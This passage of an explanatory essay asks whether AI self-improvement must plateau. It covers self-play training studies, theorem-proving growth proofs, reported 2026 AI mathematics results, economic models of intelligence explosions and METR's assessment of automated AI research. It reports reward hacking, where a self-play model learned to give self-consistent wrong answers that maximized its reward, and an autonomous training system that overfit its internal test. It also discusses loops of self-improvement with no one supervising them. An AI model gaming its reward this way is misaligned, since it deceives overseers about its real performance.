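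| Gate | What the solver's reward depends on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | The true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement among the model's answers | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | The true output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement among the model's answers | under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, the Python training data filled up with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, for example because Python printed a set in a different order. The model then learned nothing useful, even from a reward based on the true output. Such programs can't be written in the simple language, where the same reward left the model performing about as well as it had at the start.

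When the model was rewarded for agreeing with itself, it learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 updates on Python, its reward was close to the maximum while its accuracy was close to zero. This happened faster when the reward for writing problems used the true outputs. Pu and colleagues think the cleaner problems made it easier for the model to agree with itself.

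The paper concludes that stability depends more on the gate than on the reward. A model that never learned whether its answers were right did almost as well as one that did. But its training wasn't closed, because Python still determined which problems it saw. The runs also lasted at most 700 updates, and self-generated rewards can take longer than that to fail, so the 67% result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is safe indefinitely.

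Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice from test accuracy alone. When the gate let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the agreement reward and the true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

Learning eventually stopped even with a perfect gate. The model trained with both checks improved quickly for 160 updates, then more slowly until about update 440, where it plateaued. In the runs that relied on agreement with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposed problems were entering training by the late stages. Pu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the model's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty. Loosening the gate didn't help, and they suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

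Liu and colleagues argue that self-play can continue only if each round's data contain more structure that the current model can learn, which they estimate with a measure called epiplexity. In a small experiment with the tasks from *Absolute Zero*, the estimate fluctuated from round to round instead of rising. The solver got worse, and the problems became repetitive. A bigger model doesn't automatically solve this. With the problems held fixed, the estimate first rose with the size of the solver and then fell, a decline they attribute to the largest models memorizing the data.

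Liu and colleagues propose three remedies. First, gains in solving problems should also improve how the model writes and checks them, for example by turning a good solution into a new question. Second, the model's size or thinking time should grow as the problems get richer. Third, the model should look for outside documents relevant to its failures and build problems around them. By proposing this last remedy, which brings outside information into the loop, they also concede a point to the skeptics. They have not shown that the three remedies together prevent a plateau. They acknowledge that their measure is new, that learnable structure isn't always useful, and that the first remedy currently works only where answers are easy to check.

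### A proof that self-play can keep growing

On the other side of the question, Chen and Li (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, the number of theorems a self-play system can prove grows exponentially.

They picture all theorems as points in a network. A link joins two theorems if any prover that the system might train has similar chances of proving both. In each round, the system trains a prover on a set of theorems whose proofs it already has. A conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to linked ones. Because linked theorems are similarly difficult, the prover will usually prove the new ones after a few attempts. A proof checker confirms the proofs, and the new theorems become the training set for the next round.

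For the known region to grow exponentially, enough links must lead out of it. The theorem requires an infinite network and a constant κ such that, for every finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the set's links lead outside. Let ε be the share of the training set that the prover fails to master. After t rounds, the number of theorems the system can prove is at least

C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ,

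where C depends on ε, the network and the starting set. The guaranteed number grows if ε is below 1/(2κ²).

Suppose every theorem has three neighbors and the links never form a loop. Then κ = 3 is enough, and the limit on ε is 1/18, or about 5.6%. If the prover fails on 1% of its training set, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round and doubles in a little over seven rounds. The guarantee disappears at a failure rate of 6%. It also disappears if the theorems lie on a flat grid. A block of 100 by 100 theorems has only 400 links leading out, 1% of the total, and this share shrinks as the block grows, so no value of κ works for every block.

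Nobody knows which picture mathematics resembles more. Chen and Li illustrate their definition of a link with a family of cryptography problems, each one step from the next. These problems form a closed ring, which lacks both the infinite size and the connections that exponential growth requires.

Chen and Li's theorem depends even more on the assumption that a fixed number of examples is always enough to train a prover, from the same class of models, that masters nearly all of the current training set. This must be true even when the set contains a billion times as many theorems as it did at the start. It could be true if a few methods prove them all, but then many of the theorems may be minor variations. If the theorems need ever more new ideas, a model of fixed size will eventually be unable to store them all. Chen and Li's assumption therefore includes Schaul's condition of sufficient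 capacity. As with the collapse theorems, the conclusion is only as believable as the theorem's conditions, which nobody has checked in a real system.

The theorem's guarantee also concerns the number of proofs, regardless of how interesting they are, so a system could meet it by proving longer and longer sums. Chen and Li take this seriously because the conjecturers in earlier systems tended to write statements that were complicated but not deep. They propose measuring how many theorems lie within a few links of something the prover can prove. By this measure, six theorems from two fields score higher than six from one. They also describe a conjecturer that chooses its next theorems to increase this variety.

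### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that such systems can't exceed human level, because a computer can check a proof that no person was able to find. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

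The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. A day after the proof's release, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it was correct. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and the reviewers made sure that it proves the Riemann hypothesis itself and uses no extra assumptions.

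That second check is necessary. In September, OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

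Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI published a result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n data points. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, says the paper, by an unnamed internal model, gives both a faster method and a limit on how efficiently a circuit can compute the transform, even if it reuses calculations across several signals. The limit is more telling than the faster method because it covers every possible circuit of the kind the paper considers, so nobody could have established it by trying out algorithms.

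Levent Alpöge helped Claude with the Riemann proof, which affects how much of the result can be credited to Claude alone. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work toward the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

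People contributed even less to the solutions that OpenAI released on October 6. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The release contained more than 700 manuscripts and covered 90 of the 500 top open problems on one list. Together, these results rule out a ceiling at the human level in mathematical research, because mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for generations without solving them.

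They bear on the sampling argument too. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. This is what one would expect if training makes known steps more reliable and so allows longer chains of them. But his first impression of the full proof, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), was that it was completely different. It will take time to learn whether the full proof contains a new idea or only an extremely long combination of old ones, since Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it.

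The role of reinforcement learning is less clear than the results. The charts that Ord analyzed show that OpenAI has trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning since o1. But the companies' announcements about the mathematics mainly describe what happened after training, including the prompts, the cost, the checking and the division of labor. In August, OpenAI said that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten earlier problems. According to that statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments first and put them into Lean afterward. Lean's use in certifying those finished arguments doesn't show whether it had also supplied rewards during training.

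A better test of reinforcement learning's contribution would give the same problems and computing time to versions of a model from before and after that stage. Without such a comparison, pretraining, longer thinking and human guidance could each account for part of the success. The proofs refute the claim that AI built with present methods can't surpass people in mathematics, but they don't show that a self-play loop produced the ability or could extend it without limit.

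### When the tests have to be invented

Mathematics already has a standard of correctness. Whether methods that work in mathematics can reach superintelligence depends partly on whether they also work on tasks for which nobody has yet written a test.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes AI research. That covers much of engineering, and any part of science where an experiment or an accurate simulation gives a clear answer. Skills learned on tested tasks can also carry over to other tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on code improved performance in mathematics, and in *R-Zero*, practice on mathematics raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on general reasoning by almost five points. However, these gains were still measured on tests with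 known answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Science also requires deciding what to test. Riemann posed his own question, but OpenAI's model solved open problems that mathematicians had already posed. The 2026 results therefore show an extraordinary ability to answer questions but are much weaker evidence of an ability to ask good ones. Chen and Li's problem with complicated but shallow theorems shows that this difficulty exists even in mathematics, where a checker can confirm that a statement is true but not that it matters.

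Outside mathematics, an invented test can also be wrong. A system that studies aging might choose to measure success by the level of some substance in the blood, then find a drug that lowers the level without making anyone live longer. The system would be improving at the wrong thing, even though its experiments were real and its measurements accurate. Experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest that such errors could do damage for some time before anyone noticed them. Their gate checked only whether a program runs and gives the same output each time, and there is no equally simple check on whether a scientific test measures what it should.

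Schaul's answer is to use many narrow tests instead of one universal one. He calls them language games, and each is a set of rules for an exchange in language, with a score at the end. No single game has to be perfectly aligned with the final goal, as long as the system can drop those that do more harm than good. The system can judge this after playing a game for a while, which is easier than predicting it in advance. Because the rules of a game are code, a language model could write new games for itself. *G-Zero* (2026) is an early attempt to extend self-play without outside data to open-ended writing.

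Human scientists also work without an infallible judge of their tests, and they abandon a measure when it stops predicting anything they care about. If the lack of a perfect judge were enough to impose a ceiling, human science would have one too. A proof that AI must stop at the human level would need to show that people can recognize a bad test in some way that a machine can't, and none of the theorems about self-improvement addresses this.

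But someone or something has to decide which games do more good than harm. Schaul suggests comparing them against a sample of the tasks the observer cares about. For unsolved scientific questions, that sample can contain only past discoveries, and a game that would have led to those may not lead to the next one. A system could instead favor the games at which it is improving fastest, but it might improve fastest at something trivial. Schaul leaves open whether a signal of this kind could keep the system varied and aligned over time.

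## AI systems that do AI research

A system that writes its own tests already redesigns part of its training. An AI system that does AI research can also change the learning algorithm, the tasks, the verifier and the size of the model. A ceiling on one training loop doesn't limit such a system, because the system can replace the loop. People made the rounding fix that raised the asymptote in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, but an AI system could make such a change too.

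Even if every training method has a ceiling, there may be no ceiling that applies to all of them. If three methods have proven ceilings of 50, 60 and 70, a system that moves from one to the next still gets past the first two. To prove that AI research has a limit, someone would have to show that the ceilings stay below some level whatever the researcher changes. Lu's computability theorem holds for every possible redesign, but a superintelligence could exist within the limit it sets.

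The claim that self-improvement will stall is therefore a claim about diminishing returns. Each improvement may require more research than the last, and self-improvement would stall if better AI systems didn't supply the extra research fast enough.

### Doublings of efficiency

Economists have a standard model of research with diminishing returns, which Charles Jones published in 1995. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord explains how people apply it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given computer can do, and let L be the amount of research labor. Efficiency then grows at the rate

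dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. The exponent β is above zero and reflects how new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people. The amount of research labor is then L = CA, where C is the available computing power and A is how efficiently the software uses it. Better software is equivalent to more researchers, who improve the software further. If C stays fixed, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β.

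The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first one takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
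| Second | 24 | 14.3 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 17.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 96 | 20.2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 24.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Time for all of the first ten | 1,023 years | 25 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, but only twice as much labor is available, so it takes twice as long. When r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so it takes about 30% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 41 months.

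Efficiency has no ceiling even when r is below 1. With r at 0.8, improvement slows from the start, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in 25 years on the same computers. So a proof that r is below 1 would rule out an explosion, but it would not show that improvement stops.

The model describes an increase in the amount of AI labor, not in how intelligent the AI is, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, but he notes that the model doesn't cover this actual intelligence explosion.

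### Why infinity needs ever shorter cycles

The 41 months in the last column come from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that accounting for these steps changes the model's predictions.

Suppose each cycle adds the square of the current level. In the continuous version, the level goes to infinity within a finite time. In steps, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which takes 15 months if each cycle takes three months. The level never reaches infinity, because by any date the system has completed only finitely many cycles, and each one has added a finite amount.

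Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth cycle takes. The level goes to infinity in finite time if and only if

1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. the gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

The first condition requires the time per cycle to approach zero quickly. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum is infinite. A system with those cycle times would never reach infinity, even if each cycle multiplied its level by a huge number. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and the system reaches infinity even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to its level.

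In the r = 2 case above, the fortieth doubling would have to take about 43 seconds. Training and testing a new model in that time seems implausible, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

This is a real proof, and its main assumption, that improvement comes in separate steps, is easy to accept. But it rules out only literal infinity, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. The sequence that passed three million in five cycles satisfies the theorem. Ord concludes that when a feedback loop's returns are strong enough, growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote becomes the normal case.

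### Computing power and the work left to people

Extra AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for computers on which to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can take the place of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is the computing power for research and γ its weight, research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

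When σ is above 1, labor can largely replace computing power. When it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. The difference becomes enormous as labor grows, as this example with γ = ½ and fixed computing power shows:

| Research labor | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

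Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, prove that if σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone happens whenever the returns to research are high enough. They also prove that if σ is below 1, research effort stops growing however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to become so much easier to find as research advances that even a fixed team of people would set one off. They find this implausible.

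They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory results. The first was 2.58, which means labor can easily replace computing power. The second was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labor can't replace computing power at all.

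The two estimates differ in what they count as an input. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies used so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as happens when one input can replace another. The second counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, and wages again became a smaller share of their costs, as would happen if people's work could not replace the experiments.

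Neither estimate is strong. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate has better data but ignores the growing amount of computing needed to test ideas on large models. The value of σ therefore remains almost completely uncertain, even though the mathematics shows that it matters a great deal.

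People can be a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a limit for the case where AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. If σ between the tasks is below 1, then even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is now the human labor alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people could do by themselves. At 99%, it is 10,000 times. If σ is close to zero, the limits are only about 10 and 100.

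This lemma is the nearest thing to a proof that AI research by AI systems must level off, but it assumes that α stays fixed. Much AI research is meant to raise α, and the limit goes to infinity as α approaches 1. The lemma also limits the amount of research per year, not what the research achieves. A laboratory that works at a constant 100 times the human rate keeps making discoveries, as a fixed number of scientists would. The same is true of Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck.

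### Measuring the strength of the loop

Theorems can't supply the values of r, σ and α, so the dispute about a coming explosion is mostly one about estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into three links whose strengths can in principle be measured. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loop sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power from outside, if the product of these three numbers is greater than 1:

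- the return to research, which is r in the model above
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Past data suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency would thus raise research effort by about 50%, but a self-sustaining loop needs a 100% increase.

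Cunningham and colleagues very roughly calculate the loop's strength at about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the number has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

The figure depends heavily on the growth rates they assume. One estimate they cite has software efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it. Inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

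The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose that training consists of two processes that initially cost the same. If AI systems make one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Other improvements are limited too. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary rise above the threshold a growth spurt, and they expect the largest spurts where results are easy to check.

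Data may be the input that AI research can't speed up. If so, better algorithms would soon lack good material to learn from, just as extra researchers would lack computers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The data argument is more convincing for broad capabilities, because they depend on data from the world. Self-improvement can still accelerate in narrow capabilities, where a program can check the work. The resulting system would be extraordinarily good at making AI training cheaper but would still fall short of superintelligence.

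Others reply that data will not become a bottleneck, because most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from existing data. More capable AI also brings in money that can pay for more data, and people's use of it produces data as a by-product. A reader of Nathan Lambert's essay, discussed below, adds that models can generate a nearly unlimited supply of useful mathematics. This works where a checker exists, but not for questions such as the long-term effects of a drug.

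### How far the sceptics think the loop falls short

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the same scale as before, well below the 0.6 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam expects AI systems to become superhuman wherever machines can check the answers, and to improve themselves with increasing independence. But he doubts that this becomes a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

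Part of Naam's evidence is the difference between how AI models perform on tests and in real research. On METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person three hours. OpenAI's published figures show that, without human help, its models completed 86% of its researchers' own tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. The results for July 2026 were close to the seven-month average. Extrapolating from test scores, Naam would have expected one of OpenAI's recent models to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

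Gains in reliability compound over long tasks, as in the 20-step example, so a seemingly modest gain could make today's short horizon much longer. Agents can also notice a failure and try again. Naam acknowledges that the tasks inside OpenAI differ from METR's and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Noah Smith, who published the essay and says he is agnostic about it, expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects fairly soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. Naam's estimate is about the speed of progress and does not establish a ceiling. A loop with a strength of 0.2 still speeds up research, and people keep adding computing power and ideas from outside.

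In *Lossy self-improvement*, on his site Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems have become central to AI development, but he expects three kinds of friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers do the harder job of making many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of refining a model lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must stay good at everything else. A second obstacle is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. Finally, people decide who gets the computers, and Lambert doesn't expect them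 to give billions of dollars' worth to an unsupervised system.

Lambert illustrates the second friction with Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If AI makes 90% of a job instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. This is the human-bottleneck lemma with σ near zero, and it has the same gap, because the 10% can shrink.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, replies to this kind of objection. It grants that people are still better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. But it argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that progress in between is mostly incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work AI systems are good at. Even if these systems never learned to choose problems well, each researcher could still direct far more work than before. And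 models may later acquire judgment, as they have other skills they once lacked.

Neither side has a proof. Lambert relies on his experience of how laboratories train models, and Anthropic extrapolates from its own recent progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, although it acknowledges that progress could stall, either because its curves are S-shaped or because chips or electricity run short. It considers a stall unlikely. It has already seen an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Once Claude was writing so much of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck.

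### Progress inside Anthropic

According to the June account, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that it still implies researchers got more than twice as much done, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

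Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The exercise has a fixed goal and an exact measure of success, so it tests the part of research where models are likely to do best.

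A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score was how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all the experiments. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is common for ideas that look good in small experiments. This is one reason the cost of large experiments matters so much for σ.

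To test models' judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 scored 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judging model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The results show that models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that models could direct a project.

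All of these figures come from the company itself. In the autumn, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. Its main finding, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

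METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. People still ran the research, mostly with AI systems as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The answers came from informal polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. If they were right, the gap between a twelvefold productivity gain and a twofold acceleration would suggest bottlenecks. AI's share of the acceleration corresponds to a factor of about 1.7, which is what a twelvefold speedup on 45% of the work would produce if the other 55% were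 unchanged.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. The index may overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

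Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means the strongest evidence about bottlenecks is private.

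People interpret the report very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes it to show that there are no clear bottlenecks, and that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

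The report is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does little for AI research, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. A tool that doubled everyone's speed once and then stopped improving would produce the same 1.9. Leading AI companies have also kept adding staff and computing power, and the threshold concerns what would happen if they stopped. Finding out whether the strength of the loop is above 1 would require knowing how much each further gain in capability speeds up research, over several generations of models.

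### A training run without people

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a team at Amazon ran for several weeks without human intervention. The system handled post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, for a model with 30 billion parameters. It aimed to do well in a public contest run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which models solve logic puzzles by working out hidden rules.

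In each round, eight copies of an agent started from the same training software. One ran it unchanged for comparison, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as changes to the mix of data or the training schedule. They wrote the code, ran the training, fixed failures and measured the results. A separate agent then compared their findings, and another used the comparison to write instructions for the next round.

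| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score in the public contest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, when the best human entry had 0.87. By round three, the agents had found that practicing one weak type of puzzle greatly raised the internal score but hardly changed the contest score. The system concluded that its internal test had become misleading. It then looked for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the contest score, and found some.

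This bears on the problem of invented tests, because the system identified a bad measure and stopped relying on it, which it could do because the contest supplied an independent score. With only the internal test, round three would have looked like a big improvement and round four like a setback. The system also used the contest score to guide its search, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.86 may partly reflect luck or overfitting to that set of puzzles.

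Other limits matter more for self-improvement. People built and checked the starting software, so the agents searched only among changes that were likely to run. An earlier design, in which specialized agents passed unfinished work to one another like a human team, had failed. The result comes from one model, one contest and one campaign that nobody has repeated. Shi and colleagues have also run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human entries for comparison, so those runs show only that the process can finish at that size. Other projects, such as *EvoTrainer* (2026), keep people involved. Its agent diagnoses problems and proposes changes, and a person approves each training run.

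The campaign was also not recursive, because every round started from the original software and model, and only advice about where to search carried over. Shi and colleagues chose this design because when agents built on one another's intermediate results, random variation accumulated and nobody could tell which changes had helped. A self-improving system has to build on its own results, so it would need a way to control that variation even though testing each change requires a full training run.

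## Systems that outcompete people without being superhuman

Suppose someone proves that no self-improvement loop can produce better work than the best human experts do. The proof couldn't cover mathematics, where AI has already passed that level, but it might hold for medicine, engineering or law. Even there, it would limit only the quality of each piece of work. A system at that limit could still become cheaper and faster, its owner could run more copies, and each copy could share what it learned with all the others.

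### Quality, speed and numbers

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his three forms of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields, and it is best at work that can be divided into parts.

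A quality ceiling directly rules out only the first form. Whether it rules out superintelligence altogether depends on what it means to greatly exceed the best humans. The proof does rule it out if the comparison covers only the best single piece of work that one copy can produce. But if the comparison also counts how much a system gets done in a year, a large group of expert-level copies might qualify as superintelligent.

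Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence more narrowly, excluding companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A group of AI copies would be harder to exclude, because any copy could hold a real-time conversation and look up what the others had found.

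In the book, Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually lead to the others. A million fast, expert-level researchers might discover how to build a quality superintelligence, so a proof that quality has a ceiling would have to cover anything they might invent.

### A million experts at two dollars an hour

In a hypothetical example, a human expert costs $100 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. An AI system does work of the same quality at a fiftieth of the price and ten times the speed, and its owner runs a million copies around the clock.

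| | One human expert | One AI copy | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one expert-hour of work | $100 | $2 | $2 |
| Expert-hours of work per year | 2,000 | 87,600 | 87.6 billion |
| Total cost per year | $200,000 | $175,200 | $175 billion |
| Time for a 2,000-hour project that nobody can divide | 1 year | 8.3 days | 8.3 days |

Each copy costs less than one expert and does the work of 44. Together, the million copies do as much work as 44 million experts, although none of it is better than an expert's.

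The last row shows a case where greater numbers don't help. Waiting also reduces the AI system's speed advantage. If the project includes a six-month experiment, the human expert needs 18 months and the AI system needs just over six, so it finishes less than three times as fast.

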